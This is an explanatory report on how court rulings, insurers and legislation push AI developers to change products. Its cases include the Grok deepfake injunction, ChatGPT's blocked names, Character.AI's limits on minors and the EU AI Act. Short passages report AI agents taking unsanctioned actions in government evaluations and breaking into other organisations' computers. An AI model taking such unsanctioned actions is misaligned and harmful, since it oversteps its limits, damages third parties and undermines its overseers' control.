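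Other pressure continued after March, so even a later change would be hard to attribute to the Dutch court. On the day of the judgment, the European Parliament voted by 569 to 45 for an EU-wide ban on AI services that undress people without consent, according to The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026). The vote set Parliament's position on amending the AI Act but did not itself change the law. Minnesota banned AI-generated fake nudes, and in September a federal judge left that ban in force while xAI challenged it under the US Constitution, according to Nieuws.nl's *Rechter handhaaft verbod AI-naaktbeelden in Minnesota* (2026).

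The Amsterdam order may still have made xAI more reluctant to relax its January restrictions, since doing so could now cost it €100,000 a day. It may also have led xAI to extend them to the separate app, which the judge had criticised it for apparently leaving out. Tests of the app before and after 26 March could show whether it did, but none appear to be public. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in London to order permanent safeguards in Grok, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok making*. She evidently thought that neither xAI's promises nor the Dutch order protected her enough.

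### The state of the case

No appeal was publicly known by early December 2026. Dutch law normally allows four weeks to appeal against an interim judgment, so the deadline has probably passed. There is also no public record of xAI's written confirmation or of a penalty payment.

Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) suggested that the injunction could set a precedent in Europe. But the judge's brief reasoning on the GDPR gives other courts little to follow. Either side could still start full proceedings, in which a judge would have more time to examine xAI's safeguards.

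## What companies change after a ruling, and in which countries

The Amsterdam judge told xAI which images Grok must not produce, but not how to prevent them. Courts usually leave that choice to the company. A developer that loses a case over an AI output has seven main options, and it can combine them:

- Correct the one output, for example by training the model further on the right answer.
- Filter a name or subject so that the system refuses to discuss it.
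- Change the product everywhere, for example by checking every accusation against its sources before a user sees it.
- Make the same change only for users in the country where it lost.
- Withdraw the feature or the whole product from that country, as OpenAI did in Italy for four weeks in 2023.
- Settle with the claimant, usually on confidential terms.
- Appeal, and change as little as possible until a higher court has ruled.

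Companies can put off changes more easily in some courts than in others. The Amsterdam order took effect immediately, even if the companies appealed. In an American federal court, a developer that fails to get a suit dismissed is not yet under any order. But it has no automatic right to appeal immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a summary of a suit against a chatbot company by the free-speech organisation FIRE. The developer normally has to hand over internal documents before it can appeal, so it may prefer to settle.

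Companies can also choose their arguments to avoid an unwelcome ruling. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, thinks this is why OpenAI did not rely on Section 230 against the radio host Mark Walters. A judge might have held that AI outputs are not speech, and OpenAI could then have lost its First Amendment protection as well. It could also win on ordinary defamation law without Section 230. Tran is inferring OpenAI's motives, but the strategy makes sense for any company that expects more suits.

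### When one country's rules spread through markets

If a company changes its product in countries where no court has asked it to, something other than the order must explain why. The law professor Anu Bradford has the best-known theory of how this happens. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that EU rules shape commerce worldwide without any treaty. Companies accept the rules to keep selling in the EU, and then often follow them elsewhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gave five conditions for this to happen:

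- The jurisdiction has a consumer market so large that companies cannot afford to leave it.
- It has institutions that are able to make and enforce rules.
- It has the political will to make strict ones.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Investors can take their money to another country, but consumers mostly stay where they are.
- Companies find it impractical or unprofitable to treat each market differently. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

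She had legislatures and regulators in mind, and court rulings meet her conditions only in part. They best meet the condition of immobility, because Google cannot move its German users to a country with more lenient judges, and people harmed by an AI output can often sue at home. Whether a ruling meets the market-size condition depends on the court. Few developers would give up the German market, but a small tribunal in British Columbia has much less leverage.

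Courts have some of the institutional capacity needed to govern AI. They can get a company's attention with a penalty for each violation, but judges have no engineers, see only the disputes that claimants bring, and do not check afterwards whether a product has improved. They also cannot pursue a strict policy over many years as a legislature can. Four days after the Munich court was strict with Google's AI Overviews, the Berlin court was lenient. If a developer redesigns its product after one first-instance ruling, a higher court may later make the work unnecessary.

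Non-divisibility matters most, and AI products often don't meet this condition. Developers typically use one model in many countries, and training another just for Germany would be very expensive. But many restrictions are in separate software that filters prompts or answers and can vary by the user's location. X geoblocked some of Grok's images this way, and OpenAI verified ages only in Italy. Bradford lists geoblocking among the developments that could weaken the Brussels Effect.

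A company may still have other reasons to keep a single version. The law may effectively require one, as the Amsterdam order does, or the company may not want to tell Canadians that it protects them less well than Germans.

The "right to be forgotten" is a useful precedent for AI rulings because a court created it. In 2014 the EU Court of Justice held that people could ask search engines to remove certain results from searches for their names. The ruling was strict and covered a huge market, but Google at first applied it only to the European versions of its search engine. The rule spread through legislation and court cases instead. Bradford points out that the EU later wrote it into the GDPR, and that foreign courts often cite the EU court. She also describes "copycat" litigation, in which claimants elsewhere build on an EU case. AI rulings may spread this way too, since lawyers can reuse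 an argument even where the developer has not changed its product.

### A worked example

Whether a company keeps a separate national version depends partly on what each option would cost. In an example with invented numbers, a developer offers AI answers to 100 million people, 10 million of them in Country A. A court there requires it to check accusations against businesses before showing them. The checks slow the answers down and suppress some useful ones, which costs the developer €0.10 per user each year. Keeping a separate version for Country A costs €6 million a year. Withdrawing the feature there would cost €1.20 per user.

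| Situation | Strict version everywhere | Separate strict version | Withdrawal | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | €10 million | €7 million | €12 million | Separate version |
| Country A has only 2 million users | €10 million | €6.2 million | €2.4 million | Withdrawal |
| Better checks cost only €0.04 per user | €4 million | €6.4 million | €12 million | Strict version everywhere |
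| Four more countries of the same size require the same checks | €10 million | €11 million | €60 million | Strict version everywhere |
| The checks would also prevent €4 million of claims in other countries | €6 million | €7 million | €12 million | Strict version everywhere |

The developer bears the cost of the checks in Country A with either strict version, so the comparison between them depends on everyone else. One strict version is cheaper when

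(users elsewhere × loss per user) − claims avoided elsewhere < cost of a separate version.

In the first row, the developer would lose €9 million across its 90 million users elsewhere, which is more than the €6 million cost of a separate version. The two amounts would be equal if the loss were about 6.7 cents per user.

The last row shows how a ruling can change a product in countries where the ruling doesn't apply. A German judgment creates no liability in Canada, but the developer's lawyers may expect Canadian claimants to make the same argument. The example leaves out the chance that an appeal court reverses the ruling. That chance gives the developer a reason to prefer changes it can undo quickly.

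The same reasoning suggests that developers will apply a filter for one person's name worldwide, since it affects hardly any other users, but are more likely to confine age checks to one country because these inconvenience everybody.

### How far a court order can reach

A court may also try to settle the matter by making its order apply worldwide. The leading example is *Google v. Equustek*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 2017. Equustek, a small maker of network equipment, accused the distributor Datalink of passing off Equustek's products as its own and stealing trade secrets. Datalink ignored court orders and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages, but only from its Canadian search engine, and Datalink moved its offers to new pages.

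The court voted seven to two to uphold an interim order requiring Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide. If the order had covered only Canada, buyers abroad could still have found the sites, and Canadians could have used another version of Google. The majority added that Google could ask for a change if the order forced it to break another country's law. Google then persuaded a federal court in California that the order conflicted with Section 230 and was unenforceable in the United States. But in 2018 a judge in British Columbia refused to lift the order, because the American ruling did not prohibit Google from complying.

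*Equustek* was a fairly easy case for a worldwide order, since the majority saw no serious free-speech interest in Datalink's sales. Courts may be more hesitant to issue such an order against an AI answer that criticises a business, because the answer could be lawful in most of the countries where people read it.

In *Google v. CNIL*, decided in autumn 2019, the EU Court of Justice considered a €100,000 fine that the French data protection authority had imposed on Google for not applying the right to be forgotten worldwide. The court held that EU law required Google to remove results only within the EU, and to at least seriously discourage people there from finding them through non-EU versions of its search engine. It did not forbid national authorities from ordering worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved.

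Nine days later, in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland*, the court considered a Facebook post that insulted an Austrian politician. It held that EU rules on online intermediaries did not prevent a national court from ordering worldwide removal, within the limits of international law. The order could also cover other posts with essentially the same message, provided Facebook did not have to assess each one independently. This helps people defamed by AI systems, because these systems constantly reword the same claims. Together the two rulings leave worldwide orders largely to national courts.

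Enforcing such an order abroad is much harder. The US SPEECH Act of 2010 forbids American courts to enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech at least as well as American law, or the defendant would have lost under American law too. A judgment against an online service must also be consistent with Section 230. Congress passed the act after claimants sued American authors in London over books that few people in England had bought. In 2013 a federal appeals court relied on the act to refuse to enforce a Canadian judgment against a blogger in Mississippi.

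The act makes little difference to Google in the Munich case because Google does business in Germany and a German court can collect fines from it there. It matters much more to a small American developer that has no money or staff in Europe and could ignore a Munich judgment at little risk.

No treaty fills this gap. The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, under which member countries enforce many of each other's civil judgments, excludes defamation and privacy because countries disagree too much about free speech. It also excludes interim measures, so it would not have covered the Munich, Hamburg and Amsterdam orders anyway. A developer that changes its product outside the EU because of a European reputation ruling therefore usually does so by choice.

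### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped, showed an error message and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found the same error with the names of two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) adds Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza, and attributes the errors to a fixed filter on the model's text. The names worked normally in the tools OpenAI offers to software developers, so OpenAI had restricted only ChatGPT.

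The best-documented case is that of Hood, an Australian mayor who learned in 2023 that ChatGPT was naming him among those found guilty in a bribery case involving a banknote printer. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes, according to Fortune (2023). Hood threatened to sue, and Ars Technica reports that OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within his 28-day deadline. About a month after the threat, a reader of the American technology blog Techdirt noticed that ChatGPT failed when Hood's name came up.

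No court had ruled on Hood's complaint, so the threat of a suit is the best explanation for this filter. The threat came from Australia, but the filter also applied outside the country. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* reports that an attempt to generate text about Hood produced an error message.

The other names are harder to explain. Turley had complained publicly that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment scandal about him, but he told 404 Media that he had never sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Publicity is therefore the most likely cause. Scorza, an Italian lawyer who then sat on the Garante's board, had written about using the GDPR to make OpenAI delete his data, so his name was probably blocked after a data protection request. Zittrain had made no known complaint, and nobody has offered more than a guess about Faber.

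Suing OpenAI was evidently not enough to get a name onto the list. Walters's lawsuit was underway when Ars Technica tested his name, and ChatGPT wrote it normally. Unlike Hood, he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. The list matches people who complained to OpenAI better than people who sued it, though six names are too few to establish a pattern.

OpenAI's statements explained little. The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) quotes OpenAI as saying first that ChatGPT may withhold information about people to protect their privacy, and later that a tool had flagged Mayer's name by mistake. Techdirt accused Ars Technica of presenting speculation as knowledge. The Ars Technica reporter, Benj Edwards, replied in a comment that OpenAI knew of his articles and had not disputed them. OpenAI's silence is weak support for his reporting,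 but his account of Hood's filter fits the dates.

The filters blocked a name regardless of whom it referred to, so a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, showed that somebody could interrupt a session by hiding the name in faint letters inside an image. Blocking a name causes more problems for other users when many people share it, and OpenAI unblocked Mayer's within days.

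### Character.AI and its users under 18

Character.AI lets people chat with AI characters modelled on celebrities or fictional figures. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had become deeply attached to chatbots that played characters from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia argued that the app's design was defective and the companies had been negligent.

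On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* proceed. She accepted that the company could invoke its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but found that it had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims arising from its design, but not for claims arising from the ideas expressed in it. The alleged defects included missing age checks, no way to report problems, and characters that imitated human mannerisms.

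The order was provisional, and *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, highlights the judge's qualifier "at this stage". But other chatbot companies could learn from the order which features might make them liable, and age checks were an obvious place to start.

Character.AI had begun to change long before the order. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that the company introduced measures against sexual conversations with minors on the day Garcia sued. A ruling cannot have prompted these measures, which the company must have prepared earlier, perhaps because it expected the suit or because of Setzer's death.

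The much larger change came on 29 October 2025, five months after the order, when the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters from 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, it limited them to two hours a day. It also announced a system to estimate users' ages, which, according to Futurism, analyses their chats and connected accounts. The change affected about 10% of the company's 20 million users, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

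The company attributed the change to news reports, questions from regulators, and feedback from safety experts and parents. Its statement, as quoted by SiliconANGLE, does not mention the lawsuits. A defendant has good reason not to credit the people suing it, but the timing supports the company's account. In September the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had demanded information from seven chatbot companies, including Character.AI. In October California adopted SB 243, a law that requires companion chatbots to have crisis-prevention protocols and to keep sexually explicit content from minors. The same month, journalists reported that a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had kept flirting with a reporter who said she was a child.

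Regulators and publicity therefore best explain when the company acted. The lawsuits probably made it more willing to give up so many users, and the May order made them more threatening by bringing a trial closer. Without internal documents, nobody can tell whether the company would have done the same if Conway had dismissed the case.

The settlement came too late to have caused the limits. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Character.AI, its founders and Google had reached an agreement with Garcia (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. The companies also settled suits by families in Texas, Colorado and New York. Nolan (2026),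 in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability or details of the terms in the filings, so outsiders could not tell whether the companies had promised to keep the limits.

Character.AI's limits also applied outside the United States. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, tells parents that users under 18 have not been able to hold open-ended chats since 25 November 2025. No Australian court had ordered this, but the regulator had sent Character.AI formal questions that October, so it is unclear whether American pressure led the company to apply the limits in Australia.

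Meta, which was not a party to Garcia's suit, announced that parents in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia would be able to block their children's chats with AI characters. Nolan links this to a Reuters report on Meta's internal guidelines, which had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Publicity again explains the change better than the Florida order does.

Character.AI's limits on minors may not last. Kentucky sued the company in January 2026, and Pennsylvania sued it in May over characters that posed as psychiatric experts (Brown, *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, 2026). The company filed for bankruptcy in October (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). In a notice, 40 attorneys general warned that the limits were incomplete and voluntary, and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General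 Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

Character AI planned to auction its platform on 1 December, along with the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Duncan (2026) reports in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that Oregon's attorney general objected because the plan did not require the buyer to protect the chats. If Garcia had won an injunction at trial, the attorneys general could at least have cited a court's findings on what safeguards the app needed. Because the case settled, they had to negotiate the safeguards again.

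### What insurers now exclude

Insurers can spread the effect of lawsuits to businesses that nobody has sued. Until recently, many ordinary business policies covered losses from AI because they did not mention it. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares it to the "silent cyber" cover of twenty years ago, when insurers paid for hacking losses they had never priced.

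In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) sets out what each one removes:

| Form | Harm from generative AI that the policy no longer covers |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
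| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from products and completed work |

"Personal and advertising injury" normally includes defamation, so a furniture shop whose chatbot falsely calls a competitor a fraud could lose its cover under either of the first two forms. General liability policies do not usually cover a customer's purely financial loss, such as the one caused by Air Canada's mistake. Businesses insure against those claims under professional liability policies, for which the insurer W.R. Berkley has written an "absolute" AI exclusion. The exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to notice that somebody else's content came from an AI.

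*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use Verisk's forms or their own equivalents by April 2026. Its evidence is a count of 2,369 exclusion records from insurers' filings with state regulators in 49 states. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not show how many customers have it, so the count does not establish the title's claim. In July, a Verisk vice-president who had helped write the forms did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

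No particular court ruling seems to have caused the exclusions. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* says insurers asked for them because of emerging risks. The forms took effect before the Munich, Hamm and Amsterdam rulings, and the best-known American defamation ruling, *Walters*, had gone in the developer's favour. Lyons gives the more convincing explanation that an AI system can repeat one error thousands of times before anybody notices, and that insurers have few past losses on which to base a price.

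The growing number of lawsuits probably contributed to insurers' concern. A study by the insurance broker Gallagher found that AI-related suits rose by 137% between 2024 and 2025. But patent and copyright claims were the largest categories in the study, so false statements can explain only part of that concern.

The exclusions mainly affect deployers, the ordinary businesses that buy such policies. A clinic without cover has more reason to test its chatbot, stop using it or demand an indemnity from the developer. The developer may then face commercial pressure from thousands of customers, even if no court has ruled against it. But a small business that loses its cover may be unable to pay a claim, which leaves the injured person worse off. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found no state-approved product to replace the lost cover. Alana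 McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that some insurers may instead cover AI risks for a higher premium. These insurers could charge less to businesses with better safeguards, as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers.

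## Court rulings compared with legislated standards

Courts and insurers mostly deal with harm that has already happened. A legislated standard is a rule that a legislature, or a regulator acting for it, sets in advance, and a company can break it before anybody gets hurt. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gave the classic account of when each approach works better. The paper, which the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, compares liability and safety regulation on four points:

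- Who knows more about the risk, the public authority or the people who create it?
- Can those people pay for all the harm they might cause?
- Will anyone sue them?
- How much does each system cost to run?

One argument for liability is that companies usually understand their own activities better than a regulator does, and another is that courts cost little until somebody is harmed. Regulation has the advantage where a company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

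### False statements, small losses and catastrophes

Liability works fairly well for false statements about one person or business. The furniture dealer in Leipzig knows whether it delivers its furniture, and the developer can check the accusation against its sources. No regulator could determine in advance what is true of every dealer in Europe. A large developer can easily compensate one firm for lost orders, and nobody has to run an inspection system for all the businesses that AI systems describe correctly.

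The weak point of relying on court rulings is that victims may not sue. People may never learn what a chatbot told an employer about them in a private conversation, and those who do may not want to sue a company like Google. Ashley MacIsaac, who had better evidence than most, withdrew his claim within six months.

Other harms fit liability much less well. Suppose a chatbot overstates a bank fee, and five million customers each pay €4 too much. They lose €20 million between them, but hardly anyone will sue over €4. An AI agent that disabled a country's payment system might cause more damage than its developer could ever pay for. A simple formula covers both problems:

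expected liability = chance of the harm × chance of a successful claim × amount the developer can pay

The amount is the harm or everything the developer owns, whichever is smaller. The table uses invented numbers for a developer worth €20 billion.

| Harm | Size | Yearly chance | Chance of a successful claim | Expected harm per year | Expected liability per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False accusation against one firm | €200,000 | 10% | 50% | €20,000 | €10,000 |
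| Wrong fee for five million customers | €20 million | 10% | 1% | €2 million | €20,000 |
| Catastrophe | €2 trillion | 0.1% | 100% | €2 billion | €20 million |

A developer that cares only about its legal costs has no reason to spend more on prevention than its expected liability. It would take account of half the harm from false accusations, but only a hundredth of the harm in the other two rows.

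Collective claims can help when each person's loss is small. In their sample of American federal opinions, Yu and Hutson counted 37 class actions, in which one suit covers many people with similar claims. The consumer association that sued the German beauty clinic did not have to find a victim. But companies can often keep such claims out of court with arbitration clauses.

Court procedure offers no similar remedy when a defendant cannot pay, a situation Shavell calls the "judgment-proof problem" in a later survey of accident law. Anthropic acknowledged a version of this problem in a November 2026 filing made before it sold shares to the public. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer can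 also run out of money without any catastrophe, as Character.AI did.

It is less clear who knows more about the largest risks. Developers have the best access to their models, but public bodies can test them too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action during ten evaluation runs. A regulator with the right powers can order such tests before a model's release, whereas a judge will normally see the results only after somebody has sued.

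Shavell's comparison only partly fits the German and Dutch rulings, because it concerns compensation for harm and those courts mostly issued injunctions. An injunction can stop a company that couldn't pay damages, and it can prevent further harm. In effect, it is a regulation for one company. But someone still has to go to court to get it, and it rarely covers more than that person asked for.

The two approaches can also work together. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) assumes that regulators know too little about particular risks, and that liability is too weak because some companies escape lawsuits or cannot pay. Under these assumptions, either approach can be better than the other, but using both is generally better than using one alone. A regulator can set a minimum for every developer, and the threat of lawsuits can lead some to do more.

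### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

The EU has both lawsuits and regulation. Its AI Act of 2024 sets duties for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. Since August 2025 a developer of such a model has had to:

- keep technical documentation;
- give information to companies that build on the model;
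- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training material.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale in the EU or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million, sixty times the maximum xAI could owe under the Amsterdam order. Developers have until August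 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

None of these duties requires an AI system's statements about people to be true. A developer could meet all of them and still publish the accusations in the Munich case, which the judges decided without applying the AI Act. The act preserves existing rights to compensation but gives people harmed by a model no new claim for damages.

A breach of the act could still help a claimant. German law lets people claim damages for breach of a statute meant to protect them, although courts have yet to settle whether the act's duties for general-purpose models qualify. In China, the Hangzhou court has used the 2023 rules on generative AI to decide what a careful developer must do.

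The Commission's first major test concerns AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about such incidents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

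Lawyers dispute whether the EU AI Act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Legislators evidently thought a model under test could do little harm to outsiders. Negligence law has no such exemption, so a company hacked by a model under test might win a negligence claim more easily than the Commission could enforce the act.

### The two liability directives

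The EU has also changed the law on compensation, though the change does little for most people in this report's cases. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which applies to products marketed from 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A breach of regulation can therefore help a claimant win a private lawsuit, much as Shavell's argument for using both approaches would suggest.

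Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Damage to reputation |
| Psychological harm that a doctor would recognise as such | Distress without a medical condition |
| Damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work | Purely financial loss |
| Loss or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work | Breaches of privacy and discrimination |

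The Munich publishers could not recover damages under the directive, because they are companies and their complaint is about harm to their reputation. A European passenger in Jake Moffatt's position could not recover either, because overpaying for a ticket is a purely financial loss. The directive could matter much more to a parent like Megan Garcia, whose son died.

EU product liability law may not cover even a physical injury if false information caused it. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours. The author had meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise states that information is not a product.

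A developer whose chatbot gave the same advice would cite that ruling. The injured user could answer that the newspaper only printed a columnist's text, whereas the chatbot's software is the product and generated the text. The user's argument seems stronger because the software's purpose is to produce sound answers, but no court has decided the point under the new rules.

A second proposed directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped more of these claimants. The Commission proposed it in September 2022 for claims based on fault, and it would have covered any damage that national law recognises, including damage to reputation. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because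 it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally did so that October.

The directive would have changed little in the Munich or Hamburg disputes, where the claimants wanted an injunction and did not need to prove fault. Its withdrawal matters more to people seeking damages, who still depend on national law. Judges in 27 countries may continue to develop that law differently.

### American statutes that take questions away from courts

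Section 230 has already kept US courts from deciding some questions about algorithms. Yu and Hutson cite *Force v. Facebook*, in which a federal appeals court held that the statute barred claims over Facebook's recommendations of content linked to terrorist attacks, without examining whether the algorithm had caused any harm.

On 20 March 2026 the White House proposed similar protection for AI developers. Its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence asks Congress to stop states from regulating AI development and from holding developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. States could still enforce their laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety.

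Tran notes that the developer's design and the user's requests both shape an AI output, so it may be hard to say whose conduct a claim is about. In *Bouck*, for example, a fraudster supplied the scheme and Meta's tool allegedly improved the wording. Tran expects state legislatures to respond with narrow rules, such as California's requirement for crisis-prevention protocols, because developers could challenge broader ones as punishing them for what users do. The proposed shield would protect Google less in its dispute with Robby Starbuck, since nobody in that dispute used its AI unlawfully.

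The main bills before Congress in early December 2026, none of which is law, would restrict developers more than protect them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

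The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would require judges to decide what counts as an unintended action, and perhaps whether a false accusation is one.

Until Congress acts, many of these questions will go to judges anyway. Law360's *Federal Bar Discussion Looks At Courts' Role In Regulating AI* reports that the new chief judge of the federal court for Northern California asked whether Congress's "inability to pass laws" would leave courts to work out how to regulate AI. Courts can act faster than legislatures. The Amsterdam court issued its order 50 days after Offlimits first wrote to xAI, whereas the Commission got its first enforcement powers over general-purpose models more than five years after it proposed the AI Act. This comparison somewhat overstates the court's advantage in speed, because its order was provisional and concerned one chatbot.

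### Which harms reach American courts

Courts can only decide the disputes brought to them, and Yu and Hutson tried to measure how much this leaves out. On 25 April 2026 they searched the US government's repository of federal court opinions for "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning". They found 727 opinions that used either term in the first ten pages and removed 168 in which AI was not central to the dispute. They developed their categories on small batches of cases, then had the language model GPT-5 sort the rest. A human check of 50 cases showed close agreement on the subject of the dispute (a score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect).

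| Subject of the dispute | Opinions | Share of 559 |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI in the legal process | 217 | 38.8% |
| Intellectual property | 135 | 24.2% |
| Consumer protection | 86 | 15.4% |
| Data protection | 43 | 7.7% |
| Negligence and other harmful conduct | 38 | 6.8% |
| Discrimination and civil rights | 22 | 3.9% |
| Competition | 18 | 3.2% |

The paper also gives 27.08% as the share for the legal process, which does not match its own count of 217.

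The study then compared the opinions with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. Failures and limitations of AI systems made up 26.4% of the incidents but had no clear counterpart among the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up 14.9% of incidents, almost four times their share of opinions. Intellectual property made up a larger share of opinions than of incidents, and the closest category in the database contained just two incidents.

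Shavell's question about lawsuits would lead us to expect these differences. A record company knows when a chatbot reproduces its lyrics, has a statute to rely on and can pay lawyers. A job applicant may never learn that an AI system ranked her last, and under some American laws she would have to prove that somebody meant to discriminate.

The comparison is rough, however, because one person matched the two sets of categories and neither collection is a representative sample of harm. The study covers only federal courts, so it omits the state court rulings in *Walters* and *Starbuck*, which are among the most important on AI outputs. It also omits most settled cases, because settlements usually leave no opinion to count.

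### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Legislation has large gaps too. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that have no leading AI developer, counting the EU as one. They searched the legal texts, as they stood on 30 July 2026, for provisions on assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a jurisdiction had no such rule.

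Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. Eleven covered all four, but only five of those had more than one provision in each. Only 22% of all provisions were in binding law, and the rest were in documents such as strategies and guidance. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the study had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models.

The prohibitions were nearly four times as likely to concern how people use an AI system as what the system can do. An authority that enforces a ban on harmful uses must usually wait until a harmful use occurs, just as a court must wait for a claimant. The usual argument that legislation prevents harm while courts only react to it therefore holds for some rules, such as the AI Act's testing duties, but not for most provisions in this study.

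The study leaves out the United States and China, where companies build the most capable models, so it omits California's 2025 law on catastrophic risks from such models. Counting provisions also gives a vague duty the same weight as a strict one. Still, the result helps explain why courts have received so many of these disputes. In most of the twenty jurisdictions, a person harmed by a chatbot would find no binding rule written for the company that built its model.

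A legislated standard may also fail to change products abroad. Schwab and colleagues discuss the argument that a developer can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum, because the same model serves both. An opposing argument is that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires safety measures in the model itself, which would be expensive to vary by country.

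### The lawsuit to stop frontier AI development

On 12 November 2026 four American non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a California court in San Francisco, seeking restrictions that Congress has never enacted. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a narrower request, for a ban on more capable systems and on letting AI systems direct research into them.

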